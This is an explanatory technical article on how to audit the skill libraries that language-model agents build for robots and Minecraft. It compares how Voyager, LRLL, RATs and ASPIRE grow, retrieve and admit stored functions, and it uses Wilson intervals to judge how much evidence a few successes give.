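# Auditing skill libraries that AI agents write for themselves

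## What a skill library is and what auditing it means

A skill library is a collection of program functions that an AI agent has written and stored for its own later use. The agent is usually a large language model connected to a robot or a video game character. It writes a short program for each task and, if the program works, usually saves part of it as a named function that later programs can call. In *VOYAGER*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built such a library for an agent that plays Minecraft, and since 2024 several groups have done the same for robots that handle physical objects. Auditing a skill library means finding out what its functions do, alone and together, well enough to decide whether the agent may keep using and extending them.

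### A short program and the code beneath it

Take a robot arm above a table of toy blocks and bowls. Someone asks it to stack the large blocks in the blue bowl, and the language model writes two lines:

```
large = get_objs_bigger_than_area_th(blocks, 0.2)
stack_objs_in_order(["blue bowl"] + large)
```

The program is an invented example, but the two functions are real. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) shows a language model writing both. The lines read almost like English, and a reviewer could approve them in a few seconds without knowing what the arm will do.

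The first difficulty is the word "large". `get_objs_bigger_than_area_th` keeps the objects whose area exceeds 0.2. It gets each area from `get_obj_bbox_area`, which the model also wrote and which multiplies the width of an object's bounding box (the upright rectangle that just encloses it) by the height. The box's corners come from `get_obj_bbox_xyxy`, which people supplied. Nobody told the model exactly what that function returns, though Liang and colleagues remark that it could infer this from the name. So the program doesn't specify the unit of the 0.2. If the coordinates are in metres, the threshold is the area of a square about 45 centimetres across, which is too big for any toy block to pass. If they are in pixels, practically every block in view passes. The tabletop robot in *Code as Policies* had functions of both sorts, with bounding boxes in the robot's own coordinates and object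 outlines in pixels.

`stack_objs_in_order` is a short loop that puts each object in the list on top of the one before it. It follows the list order whatever the blocks' sizes, so a wide block can land on a narrow one. The loop doesn't check that the previous block stayed where the arm put it. If no block passed the size test, the list contains only the bowl, so the loop runs zero times and the program finishes without moving anything or raising an error.

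The example is enough to fix some vocabulary. The two lines are a *task program*, the code for one task. A *primitive* is a basic perception or control function that people supply, and a *skill* is a reusable piece of behaviour that the agent wrote and stored. The *call closure* of a function is that function together with everything it calls, directly or through other functions:

```
task program
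├─ get_objs_bigger_than_area_th     skill
│  └─ get_obj_bbox_area             skill
│     └─ get_obj_bbox_xyxy          primitive
└─ stack_objs_in_order              skill
   └─ put_first_on_second           primitive
```

The closure of a function f is C(f) = {f} ∪ C(g₁) ∪ … ∪ C(gₖ), where g₁ to gₖ are the functions that f calls. If functions call one another in a circle, the closure is the smallest set that satisfies the equation. Here the closure has six members, and someone who reads only the task program sees one. Software can do much of the tracing. For example, the robot library in *Lifelong Robot Library Learning* (Tziafas and Kasaei, 2024) can list the skills that a given piece of code depends on.

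*Retrieval*, the choice of which stored skills to show the model for a task, comes before any of this. Voyager, for instance, looks up the five skills whose descriptions best match the situation. If retrieval had left out `stack_objs_in_order`, the model would have written a different program for the same request.

Even the full closure leaves out much of the code and many of the models that primitives depend on. In one of Liang and colleagues' setups, `put_first_on_second` is a script that lowers a suction gripper until it touches something; elsewhere they suggest using a trained neural network instead. Their robot located objects with another network, which detected blocks more reliably under the word "square" than under "block", so the choice of noun in a program could affect whether it worked. *Towards Agentic Robots*, a survey by Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a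 skill called `open_drawer`, which may call an image-segmentation model, a grasp generator, a motion planner and a learned control model on a remote server, any of which can fail. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code generation by models that also process images, describes the central difficulty of the approach as the mismatch between code, which is made of discrete symbols, and physical execution, which is continuous and partly random.

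Agents in real systems also rely heavily on stored skills. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) counted the calls in 400 test runs of a simulated robot. The robot used at least one skill from the library in 391 runs, with an average of about 13 skill calls per run. In one of these runs, it used two stored functions to help it open a cabinet, one to estimate the direction of the pull and one to pick a suitable grasp.

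### From discarded programs to kept functions

The method dates from 2022, when Liang and colleagues gave a language model a prompt with two parts: import lines that named the available primitives, and a few examples of instructions written as comments, each followed by the code that carried it out. They added a new instruction as a comment at the end, and the model continued the text with code. The system scanned the result for import statements, names beginning with two underscores, and calls to `exec` or `eval`, two Python commands that run text as code. If it found none, it ran the program on the robot. This kind of scan protects the computer but does not prevent physical accidents, such as the arm knocking over a bowl.

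Code worked clearly better than plain language on questions that involved geometry. On 51 questions about objects and positions, such as which block is closest to a bowl, the model scored 98% when it wrote code and 58% when it reasoned step by step in words.

The model could also call functions that did not exist yet. The system searched each program for calls to undefined functions, asked the model to write them, and repeated the search on each new function. On 37 robotics programming problems, the best of four models passed 95% when it could nest functions this way and 81% when it had to write everything in one piece. Liang and colleagues also thought the nested code was easier to read, but the higher pass rate alone gives designers a reason to want nesting.

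They expected these functions to accumulate into a library. Tziafas and Kasaei reply that the 2022 system did not define functions in a controlled, reusable way, and Qin and colleagues write that systems of that period used each program for a single task and then discarded it. In *ASPIRE*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that a robot agent that throws away its fixes is effectively no more experienced at its hundredth task than at its first.

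Keeping the functions avoids that problem but changes the reviewer's job, because a mistake in a kept function can affect every later program that calls it. Qin and colleagues report that libraries check skills when they are added and rarely afterward, so a flawed skill that gets in is likely to stay. A kept function also runs under conditions that its first task didn't include. For example, a size threshold that suited one camera may later be used with another. Wang and colleagues planned for reuse when they instructed Voyager's model to make each function generic, so that more complex functions could be built from it. Reuse also means that a task program's behavior can change when nobody has edited the program itself. If the agent rewrites `get_obj_bbox_area`, the two lines about the blue bowl may do something different the next time they run.

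Some libraries hold advice, either alongside functions or instead of them. Most entries in Lu and colleagues' library are *text skills*, which describe a failure, when it occurs and how to repair it, sometimes with a sketch of code. The model reads them before it writes a program. Text skills are harder for a reviewer to trace than functions because the program contains no calls to them, even when their advice shaped it.

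### Three questions for an audit

An auditor needs to find out separately what the system can now do, what a given program will do, and what has changed since the last review.

An auditor cannot determine what a system can do from a list of skill names, because the agent combines skills. With one function that measures blocks and another that stacks them, it can also sort blocks into piles by size, even though the library has no function named "sort". The primitives still limit what the agent can do, since an arm that can only pick things up and put them down will not learn to weld. In *Robots That Write Their Own Code*, Liang and Zeng (2022) proposed built-in safety checks on the primitives, but added that new combinations of known primitives would need more work before they could be considered equally safe. Names can also overstate an ability, since a function called `stack_objs_in_order`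 may have stacked three blocks only once, in simulation.

To predict what a single program will do, the auditor needs its call closure, in the version that will run, and some facts about the scene. Liang and colleagues concede that they cannot tell in advance whether a response will be correct. Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques*, go further and say that verifying the safety of such skills is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can give the right verdict for every possible program. Many individual programs are still easy to check. The survey's other reason matters more in practice, because a skill's effect depends on the scene in which it runs, which the source code does not contain.

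Ordinary software tools can find code changes since the last review by comparing two versions of a file line by line, but this comparison doesn't show everything an edit affects. If the agent alters `get_obj_bbox_area`, the tool reports one changed function, but behaviour may change in every function and task program that calls it, directly or indirectly. Other changes matter even though they leave the code of every skill untouched. Rewording a description changes what retrieval shows the model. A new object detector changes which blocks the arm can find, and a new language model may write different programs from the same library.

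### Why researchers call these libraries interpretable

Most people who build these systems count readability among their main advantages. Liang and colleagues call their programs interpretable because they consist of code, which people can easily modify and reuse. Wang and colleagues describe Voyager's skills as interpretable and compositional, and Tziafas and Kasaei make nearly the same claim for theirs. Zhang and colleagues say that code makes robot policies "modular, inspectable, and reusable".

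Jena and colleagues make the argument most fully, comparing code with vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Such a network's competence is in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training, and in their view nobody can edit, audit or recombine it afterwards. But an engineer can read a program before it runs, restrict it to approved functions, change one line, and compare the new version with the old. Their survey distinguishes five things that researchers and vendors call a "skill", from a network's learned behaviour to a motion package in an online store, and they find that only code is inspectable, adaptable and composable at once.

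This seems right as a comparison with weights. Someone who knows where to look can find and correct the 0.2 in the blue-bowl program, whereas a trained network has no such line. Lu and colleagues are a little more careful than the rest, writing that people or agents can inspect, edit and debug robot programs "in principle". They then explain that debugging is hard because a failure can come from any of many interacting components.

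The experiments behind these claims mostly measure how well the agent performs. Wang and colleagues counted the items Voyager discovered and the tools it learned to make, and measured how far it travelled. Tziafas and Kasaei measured how often their robot completed its tasks. These are reasonable tests of an agent, but they don't show whether a person who has read the library can predict what the agent will do with it.

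One reason to doubt this is that readability, as described above, is a property of one function at a time. Any programmer can follow `get_obj_bbox_area`, and the stacking loop is no harder, but the two skills together produce the run in which nothing moves and no error appears. This is a *hidden interaction*, an effect that does not show when each skill is examined alone. Even if every function added to a library is this simple, the whole can become hard to understand, because a new function may call old ones, replace them, or displace them in retrieval. A reviewer who has read every line of two hundred functions and approved them one by one may still be unable to answer any of the three questions.

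Few people will work through a whole call closure every time, so reading also depends on names and descriptions, which the agent usually writes as well. *LILO* (2023) provides some evidence about such descriptions, though not from robots. Its system builds function libraries for tasks such as drawing figures, and a language model then names and documents the functions. *LILO* reports that the documentation made the libraries easier to interpret overall, but that some descriptions were unclear or wrong. Because the model documented the functions in sequence, it sometimes repeated a statement that was true in one context and false in another. These are selected examples from 2023 models, so they show that such errors occur and can carry over to later entries, but not how often current models make them. *LILO* adds that a wrong description may also hurt the model's own later programs, since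 the model relies on the same text when deciding which function to call.

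## Establishing how the library grows: Voyager, LRLL, RATs and ASPIRE

An audit of a skill library starts with the loop that fills it, because the loop determines what a reviewer has to check after each round of growth. If the loop only adds functions, a list of new functions covers every change to the code. If it also rewrites old functions, that list misses the rewrites, and the reviewer may have approved code that no longer exists.

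The four systems below differ in how their libraries grow, who chooses the tasks, what they store, and how stored entries get back into the model's prompt. Voyager plays Minecraft, and the other three control robots, mostly in simulation.

### Voyager stores one program per solved task

Voyager chooses its own tasks. Wang and colleagues prompted GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the agent, to "discover as many diverse things as possible". The prompt also lists the character's inventory, health and surroundings, along with the tasks it has completed or failed, and GPT-4 generates the next task. Because that task depends on the surroundings, a character that starts in a desert should learn to collect sand and cactus before iron. Two runs of the same system can therefore produce different libraries, so an audit of one doesn't cover the other.

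GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript function for the task and the game runs it. GPT-4 gets back error messages and progress reports and tries again. In one case it wrote a function to craft an acacia axe, learned from an error that Minecraft has no such item, and changed the function to craft a wooden axe. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete. If it approves, the system stores the function and asks for a new task. After four rounds without success, the system moves on to another task.

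The store is a database that pairs each program with an *embedding* of its description, which is a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model than GPT-4, writes the description. For each new task, GPT-3.5 also drafts a general suggestion for solving it. The system adds the latest feedback from the game, embeds the combined text, and puts the five programs with the closest descriptions into GPT-4's prompt.

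Nothing in this process tests the descriptions that retrieval relies on. Because the prompt holds only five retrieved programs, a new program whose description matches better than the fifth-best existing one pushes that older program out.

Wang and colleagues don't describe any step that removes or rewrites a stored program. They write of "refining" the library, but the refinement they describe happens before a program is stored. Changes are therefore easy to track, since every change to the code adds a new entry, but an old program stays available after the agent has written a better one for the same job.

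Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents it was compared with. The 63 are items in the game, not functions in the library. Each stored program takes at least one round, so the library held at most 160 programs at that point.

Without the library, the agent's discoveries levelled off in the later part of the run. The library made little difference early on. Wooden tools took 6 rounds with it and 7 without, and stone tools took 11 rounds with it and 9 without. Iron tools took 21 rounds with the library and 29 without. One run in three reached diamond tools with the library, and none did without it.

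Wang and colleagues also moved the agent to a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four tasks it had not seen. The library helped on all four. Making a compass, for example, took 18 rounds with it and 26 without. Each condition had only three runs, so the sizes of these differences are rough. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent that solved none of the four tasks by itself, made the compass in two of three runs once it had Voyager's library. An auditor may therefore find an agent using a library it did not write.

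The choice of tasks had a much larger effect than any of this. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's choices with random ones, the number of items discovered fell by 93%. Anyone predicting what a library like this will contain in a month should look closely at the prompt that proposes the tasks.

### LRLL turns groups of similar programs into functions

People have a larger role in LRLL (Lifelong Robot Library Learning), which Tziafas and Kasaei built in 2024. It learns in cycles that each begin with a few demonstrations and written hints from a human teacher. A demonstration consists of an instruction, code that carries it out, and code that uses the simulator's data to check whether it worked. The teacher has to order the cycles so that the robot can do each new set of tasks by building on skills it already has. In the experiments, a program acted as the teacher for four cycles, which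 covered moving the arm precisely, reasoning about what the camera sees, handling single objects, and rearranging several.

In the *wake phase*, the first half of a cycle, a language model (GPT-3.5) proposes tasks that vary the demonstrations, such as by changing a colour or direction, or combine them. It then writes code to perform each task and code to check for success, and the simulator runs both. Successful attempts go into a memory of examples.

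In the *sleep phase*, the system turns these examples into functions. It represents each program as an abstract syntax tree, a diagram of which operations the program contains and how they nest. Programs go into the same group if their trees match once names and constants are ignored. Here is an invented pair that would match:

```
move_to(find("red block"));    close_gripper()
move_to(find("blue bowl"));    open_gripper()

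move_to(find("green block"));  close_gripper()
move_to(find("yellow bowl"));  open_gripper()
```

The model receives the whole group and writes one function for it, with the differing parts as arguments:

```
def put_in(item, container):
    move_to(find(item))
    close_gripper()
    move_to(find(container))
    open_gripper()
```

A further round moves code that the new functions share into separate functions. The grouping depends on structure, not purpose, so two programs that do the same job with their steps in a different order go into different groups, and the library may end up with two functions for one behaviour.

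Functions only accumulate. If L is the library and C₁ to Cₘ are the groups from cycle t, the update is

L(t+1) = L(t) ∪ {abstract(C₁), …, abstract(Cₘ)}.

The model rewrites the cycle's demonstrations so that they call the new functions, and the system repeats the wake phase starting with only these demonstrations. When the robot fails at a task it managed before, the system puts a rewritten example of that task back into memory. The other examples from the cycle are no longer needed, which reduced the storage for example embeddings by a factor of eight.

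An auditor needs to read LRLL's examples because they determine which functions appear in the model's prompt. LRLL retrieves examples rather than functions, then lists the functions those examples call as import statements at the top of the prompt. A function that no retrieved example calls stays in the library but does not appear in the prompt.

The retrieval rule picks examples one at a time. At each step it takes the example i with the highest value of

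λ · cos(zᵢ, z_q) − (1 − λ) · max over j in S of cos(zᵢ, zⱼ).

Here z_q is the embedding of the new instruction, zᵢ is the embedding of the stored one, and S is the set of examples already picked. The cosine measures how similar two embeddings are, and λ sets the balance between relevance and variety. The subtracted term lowers an example's score if it resembles one already in the prompt. As in Voyager, an entry's chance of reaching the prompt depends on what else is stored.

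Tziafas and Kasaei tested forward transfer, on new combinations of the current cycle's tasks with earlier ones, and backward transfer, on the previous cycle's combinations. Their static baseline was the same kind of code-writing model with a fixed prompt, to which they appended each cycle's demonstrations.

| Average success | Static baseline | LRLL without sleep phase | Full LRLL |
|---|---|---|---|
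| Forward transfer | 65.1% | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| Backward transfer | 78.9% | 89.6% | 93.5% |

The 88.1% looks slightly too high. The four scores behind it are 100, 80, 94 and 70.2, which average about 86%. This doesn't change the ranking.

Most of the forward gain came without any new functions. The version with no sleep phase, which retrieves successful examples but never writes functions, beat the baseline by about 15 points. Writing functions added another 5 to 8 points, depending on which average is right. But when Tziafas and Kasaei skipped the wake phase and had the model write functions straight from the demonstrations, forward success dropped to 51.3%, well below the baseline. With so few examples, the model usually wrote one function per instruction, which added entries without making the code more general.

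LRLL's higher backward average reflects better performance the first time round, not later improvement in old skills. For both LRLL and the baseline, each backward score after the first cycle is identical to the previous cycle's forward score. For example, LRLL scored 94% on its third-cycle combinations when they were new and 94% when it returned to them a cycle later. It is still good news that adding functions did not measurably reduce performance on earlier tasks, but the test covers only the previous cycle, so it doesn't show whether the first cycle's tasks still worked after the fourth.

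### RATs practises before anyone gives it a task

In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues introduced RATs (Robotics Agent Teams), which builds its library through what they call play. During play, a language model rather than a person suggests several tasks, based on the scene, a summary of the existing skills and the outcomes of recent attempts. The summary gives each skill's name, description and success record but not its code.

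The system then chooses among the suggestions by multiplying two scores. The novelty score averages 1/√(n + 1) over every pairing of an object and a skill in the task, where n is the number of earlier attempts with that pairing. An untried pairing counts 1, and one tried three times counts ½. The other score is 4r(1 − r), where r is the average success rate of the skills the task needs. It peaks when r is one half, so the robot favours tasks that are neither very easy nor very hard. For learned skills, the system uses a cautious estimate of the success rate (the lower end of a Wilson confidence interval), so that one lucky success doesn't make a skill look reliable.

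Zhang and colleagues trace one such choice. At iteration 15 of a run, the suggestions included closing a drawer and lifting a tissue box. Both were new, so each had a novelty score of 1. Closing the drawer had an estimated success rate of 0.9, which gave it a score of 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. The lifting skill had worked 5 times out of 12, which gave a cautious estimated success rate of 0.193 and a score of 0.62. The robot therefore tried to lift the tissue box. It failed four times, and the system responded by adding a function called `adjust_grasp_to_centroid`, which moves the grasp towards the middle of the object.

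The records of old skills affect which new ones appear. If the system wrongly counts some lifts as failures, the robot will choose different tasks and write different functions, even though no one has changed any code.

The library gains new functions in two ways. After a successful task, a model extracts up to two reusable pieces from the program that worked. It is told to replace specific object names with parameters and to avoid copying existing skills. After failures, another model drafts a function that might supply a missing ability, and the draft enters the library on trial, before it has contributed to any success. For example, when the robot failed to open a drawer at iteration 2, the system added a pull-direction function and a grasp function. By iteration 15, the robot had used the direction function seven times and the grasp function never. Both later helped it pull a drawer and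 open a cabinet.

Functions from the two sources soon depend on each other. The skill `push_object_closed` came from a successful attempt to close a drawer. Its direct calls, with one of them followed a level further down, look like this:

```
push_object_closed                     extracted after a success
├─ localize_object_with_molmo_sam3     skill
├─ get_axis_aligned_pull_direction     drafted after a failure
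│  └─ get_observation                  primitive
├─ close_gripper                       primitive
└─ push_surface_inward                 extracted after a success
```

A reviewer who checked only the origin of `push_object_closed` would see working code from a completed task. They would miss that the function's definition of "out" comes from the function drafted after the failed drawer attempt.

RATs keeps better records than Voyager or LRLL. Each entry has the source code, a description, preconditions, expected effects, dependencies, provenance (where the skill came from), counts of uses and successes, and a reliability label. The system lists skills with good track records first for the planning model, then loads the skills the model selects together with their dependencies.

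The library also changes more, because every five iterations a maintenance agent can merge, rewrite or delete entries. Skills that keep failing are hidden from the planner. A rewrite of `get_axis_aligned_pull_direction` would also affect `push_object_closed`.

Zhang and colleagues tracked one library over 50 iterations in MolmoSpaces, a set of simulated household scenes. The library grew from 6 learned functions after 10 iterations to 27 after 50, while a separate memory of failures grew from 8 written lessons to 121. These lessons are text skills, and the models that plan and write programs use the relevant ones. After 50 iterations, an auditor who counted only the functions would miss more than four fifths of the entries.

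The main performance result comes from a different benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, which takes simulated tabletop tasks and changes the objects' positions or the task itself. Zhang and colleagues ran 60 tasks from ten starting arrangements each. Success rose from 23.2% with CaP-Agent0, an existing agent that works from primitives alone, to 43.8% with RATs. Not all of that is due to the library, since RATs also plans, checks and retries more thoroughly. A second experiment separated the two effects:

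| LIBERO-PRO success | No play | Random play | Self-chosen play |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaP-Agent0 | 23.2% | 24.7% | 32.3% |
| RATs planning and checking | 36.3% | 38.3% | 44.3% |

The 44.3% figure differs slightly from 43.8% because it comes from five trials per task instead of ten. Better planning and checking alone raised success by 13 points. The library from self-chosen play added about 9 points to the simpler agent and 8 to the full system. Random play ran for the same number of iterations but added only about 2 points. As in Voyager, much of the gain depended on how practice tasks were chosen.

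Some losses don't show in the averages. In MolmoSpaces, the library raised the full system's overall success rate from 32.8% to 38.0%, but its success rate at picking up objects fell from 45% to 37%. The simpler agent's rate for picking also fell, from 23% to 14%, though it improved a great deal at closing things. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a retrieved skill can hurt when it doesn't suit the task. This gives auditors a reason to check results by type of task before accepting that a larger library is better.

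Another of their examples weakens the case for relying on call closures. They gave CaP-Agent0 the library from LIBERO-PRO and tested it in RoboSuite, a different simulator. Success at lifting an object with two arms rose from 10% to 34%, although the skills came from practice with one arm. In the run they examined, the program called none of the stored functions. The model had them in its prompt and wrote new code with the same structure, so tracing the program's calls would suggest that the library played no part.

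### ASPIRE stores repairs as written advice

ASPIRE, which Lu and colleagues first released in July 2026 and revised in October, is designed to let the library's contents influence which task comes next. People supply the list of tasks, and a coordinating agent decides the order. The agent may pick a task that fills a gap in the library or one that tries an existing skill again.

A coding agent then writes a program for the task, runs it, and studies a record of every primitive call, with inputs, outputs and images from before and after. In one task, a simulated household robot had to fetch a radio from a table but never reached it. The record showed that the robot had detected the radio but the motion planner kept returning errors, because the program's target position was within about 20 centimetres of the table's edge, where collision avoidance doesn't allow the robot to stand. The agent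 changed the program to try approaches from several angles, and the robot picked up the radio.

If repeated repairs don't work, the system generates several different programs, runs them all, and bases the next batch on the best ones and their remaining failures. Once a repair works, the coding agent proposes it as a skill. The coordinator stores it only after a separate agent reproduces the success.

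The stored entry is a text skill, not the program that fetched the radio. It contains advice to try other approach directions when planner errors recur near an obstacle, along with the task and test arrangements that the advice came from. The released software stores the entries in five text files, on topics such as grasping and locating objects, with an index.

If someone fixes a faulty function in RATs, every program that calls it gets the fix. Correcting advice in ASPIRE helps only future programs, because programs already written on that advice contain their own versions of the idea. The auditor would have to find those programs separately.

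Lu and colleagues describe no process for rewriting or removing entries, and they list re-validation and pruning among the things the system still needs. But the coordinator can return to weak tasks once the library is complete. Using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, they reran five of 20 longer LIBERO-PRO tasks, and average success across all 20 rose from 74.6% to 82.2%. Success on one task, which involved putting a bottle in a drawer, rose from 0% to 72%.

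It is hard to know how much of that is due to the library, because the reruns also included more debugging and results vary a lot between runs. In three runs with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, each starting from an empty library, success at opening a middle drawer was 0%, 100% and 0%, so a second attempt can make a large difference even without help from the library.

ASPIRE's results depend heavily on the model that writes the programs. These are the success rates without the wider search, except that the Opus 4.6 figure for RoboSuite comes from the main evaluation of the system:

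| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO, 60 shorter tasks | 62% | 96.4% | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO-PRO, 20 longer tasks | 48% | 82.2% | 97.9% | 87.9% |
| RoboSuite, 7 tasks | 81% | 99% | 100% | 99% |

The wider search raised Opus 4.6's score from 62% to 72% on the shorter tasks, but it had little room to improve the newer models' scores. Opus 5.5 averaged 99% across all 80 LIBERO-PRO tasks and scored 100% on two household tasks in another simulator, BEHAVIOR-1K.

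These figures can't be compared directly with the 43.8% for RATs, because ASPIRE debugs a program for each test task and then evaluates it on new arrangements of that task, while RATs is tested on tasks it did not practise. The two systems also used different models.

The library seems to contribute less to ASPIRE's success as models improve. Lu and colleagues ran the system on ten of the LIBERO-PRO tasks, both from an empty library and with entries carried over from task to task. Opus 5 scored 90.6% from an empty library and 97.0% with entries carried over, while Opus 5.5 scored 99.2% and 97.0%, respectively. Given how much single runs vary, the library does not seem to have made a clear difference for Opus 5.5 on these tasks. Opus 4.6 did benefit from a larger library when it attempted longer, unfamiliar tasks without debugging.

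Written advice can transfer to a robot with different hardware and primitives. Lu and colleagues selected three skills from simulation and gave them to an agent programming a real two-armed robot. With the skills, the robot lifted a soda can in 19 of 20 trials, up from 13, and opened and pushed a drawer in 11 of 20, up from 0. It placed a bowl on a plate every time with or without the skill, but the skill reduced the debugging needed.

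The same robot later learned to solve a Rubik's Cube over three attempts, during which GPT-6 Astra wrote down what it learned. The first attempt failed and the next two succeeded, while the average time per completed turn fell from about 17 minutes to 3. All three attempts took place in one session, so the model could draw on the conversation history as well as the stored skills. An auditor who read only the skill files would therefore have an incomplete account of why the robot improved.

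### An inventory for any library

An auditor should check published descriptions like these against the system in use. The simplest way is to save the whole library, let the loop run for a while, then save it again and compare the copies. Changed or missing entries show what the loop can do besides add. Copies saved too far apart can miss short-lived entries. Zhang and colleagues saved RATs' library every 10 iterations, while maintenance ran every 5, so a function could have appeared at iteration 11, been merged with another at iteration 15, and never shown up in a saved copy.

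The table below records the answers for the four systems, and an auditor can add a column for their own system. "Author" should cover descriptions as well as code, since different models may write them. "Provenance" means the task and evidence that led to an entry, and "dependencies" means whatever the entry needs to work. "None described" means only that the published account mentions no such record or step, so an auditor should ask the developers whether one exists.

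| | Voyager | LRLL | RATs | ASPIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of entry | JavaScript program with a description | Python function with a description; separate code examples | Python function with preconditions and effects; separate written lessons | Text skill, sometimes with a code sketch |
| Author | GPT-4 (code), GPT-3.5 (description) | GPT-3.5, starting from human demonstrations | Language models, from successful code or after failures | Coding agent proposes, coordinator stores |
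| Provenance | None described | None described for functions | Recorded for each skill | Source task, test arrangements and result |
| Dependencies | Visible only as calls in the code | Software traces them from the code | Recorded for each skill | None described; advice leaves no calls to trace |
| Rewriting | Only before storage | Examples, but not functions | Every five iterations | None described |
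| Removal | None described | Surplus examples, but not functions | Merging and deletion; failing skills hidden | None described |

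## Deciding which functions may enter the library

An admission check is the test or review that a new skill must pass before the system stores it. Voyager, LRLL, RATs and ASPIRE mostly rely on running code and seeing whether a task succeeds. They differ in who judges success, how many runs they require, and whether the code they test is the code they store.

### What each system checks

Voyager stores a program after one success, as judged by a second copy of GPT-4. This critic receives the task and a description of the character's current state, and if the task isn't complete, it suggests how to finish it. Wang and colleagues used a model as the judge because the agent invents its own tasks and they didn't want to write a success test for each one by hand.

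When Wang and colleagues removed the critic, the number of items discovered fell by 73%, a larger drop than for any other kind of feedback. This figure measures how much the critic helps exploration, since its verdict determines whether the agent moves on or tries again, but it doesn't measure how often the critic is right. The one mistake they describe is a missed success, in which the critic didn't recognise spider string as evidence that the character had beaten a spider. An error like that leads to extra attempts or keeps a useful function out of the library. From an auditor's point of view, it is worse for the critic to approve a failed program, because that adds a faulty function to the library.

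The critic also can't judge anything that the state description leaves out. Voyager's version of GPT-4 couldn't process images, so when the agent built a house, people took over as critics and corrected the building's shape.

In LRLL, one model call writes the program and a parallel call writes code that checks the result. The checking code reads exact object positions and contacts from the simulator, so camera errors don't affect it. But both calls go to the same model with the same instruction, so the program and the check can contain the same mistake. For example, if both use "left" to mean the robot's left when the person meant their own, the program moves the block to the wrong side and the check still passes. Tziafas and Kasaei put comments in the example code to explain such conventions, which should make this mistake less likely.

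A bigger gap is that LRLL tests individual programs but stores functions that the model later writes from those programs. If a task fails in the replay that follows, the system changes its memory of examples, but Tziafas and Kasaei describe no step that rejects the function. LRLL would add the invented `put_in` function from the previous section to its library based on tests with two blocks and two bowls, although the function accepts any item and any container.

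Before RATs stores a function, software checks its text to confirm that it defines a callable function, uses only available primitives and known skills, and doesn't duplicate an existing skill. A function drafted after a failure only has to pass these checks. A function extracted from a successful run has better evidence behind it, but the model may have replaced specific names and values with parameters, so the stored version can differ from the code that ran. The model also records one call with the exact arguments that worked, which shows an auditor how narrow the original evidence was.

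RATs labels every new function *experimental*. It changes the label to *verified* after at least three uses with a success rate of at least 0.5. After at least ten uses with a success rate of at most 0.2, it changes the label to *deprecated*, which hides the function from the planning model. Most of the checking therefore happens after the function has entered the library and other programs can call it. If a task has a formal goal, the system uses the simulator's data to determine whether the task succeeded. Otherwise, it uses a custom check or a model's judgement of the images.

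ASPIRE stores a repair only after a separate agent has reproduced its success. The agent that found the repair submits a proposal describing the failure, the fix and any pattern that might transfer to other tasks. A fresh agent receives the proposal and attempts the same task on some arrangements of the objects, then marks each entry as sound, defective or untested. The coordinating agent also checks that the entry uses only permitted functions.

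ASPIRE's entries are text skills, so its admission check tests whether a fresh agent can act on the advice. That agent repeats the original task, however, so the check doesn't test whether the entry correctly describes when else the advice applies. Lu and colleagues compared agents with and without skills in their experiments, but the admission check they describe includes no run without the advice. A strong model might succeed without it. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, solved ten LIBERO-PRO tasks almost every time without stored entries, so its success with a proposed entry would be weak evidence that the entry helped.

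### What a few successes prove

The success rate in a handful of runs can be far from a skill's true success rate. The *Wilson interval* gives a range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with the runs. Suppose a skill succeeded in s of n runs, so that its observed rate is p = s/n. If its true rate were r, the observed rate would vary around r with a standard deviation of √(r(1 − r)/n). The 95% Wilson interval contains every r that satisfies

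|p − r| ≤ z · √(r(1 − r)/n), with z = 1.96.

Solving for the smallest such r gives the lower end of the interval:

L = [p + z²/(2n) − z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For five successes in twelve runs, p is 0.417, z²/(2n) is 0.160, the square root is 0.164 and the denominator is 1.320. The lower end is therefore (0.417 + 0.160 − 1.96 × 0.164) / 1.320, or about 0.19. If every run succeeds, the formula simplifies to n/(n + 3.84).

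| Successes and runs | Observed rate | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 0.21 |
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 0.21 |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 0.44 |
| 5 of 12 | 42% | 0.19 |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 0.72 |
| 35 of 35 | 100% | 0.90 |

Voyager requires only one success in one run, which is consistent with a program that works about one time in five. Two successes in three uses are enough for the "verified" label in RATs, but the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate is no higher than for a single success. In ASPIRE, the original agent debugs each of the shorter LIBERO-PRO tasks on 15 arrangements. If the fresh agent succeeded on 15 out of 15, the lower end would be 0.80.

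It takes 35 successes in a row to support a claim of 90% reliability. That many runs is practical in simulation. With Opus 5.5, ASPIRE used 10,555 simulated runs for 60 LIBERO-PRO tasks, or about 176 per task, so 35 more per task would add about a fifth to the total. On a physical robot, where a person may have to reset the scene after every run, few developers will run 35 tests for each new function.

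The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble future use. Repeating a program on the same arrangement of objects adds little evidence, and 35 successes with wooden blocks don't give a lower bound on the success rate with wine glasses.

### A "verified" skill that worked one time in four

RATs had nine learned skills at iteration 15 of the run in simulated houses, just before the robot tried to lift the tissue box. Zhang and colleagues published their labels, uses and success rates. The success counts and lower ends in this table follow from those figures.

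| Skill | Successes and uses | Success rate | Lower end | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `push_surface_inward` | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.34 | Experimental |
| `push_object_closed` | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.21 | Experimental |
| `execute_top_down_grasp_and_lift` | 5 of 12 | 0.42 | 0.19 | Verified |
| `localize_object_with_molmo_sam3` | 10 of 32 | 0.31 | 0.18 | Experimental |
| `get_axis_aligned_pull_direction` | 3 of 7 | 0.43 | 0.16 | Verified |
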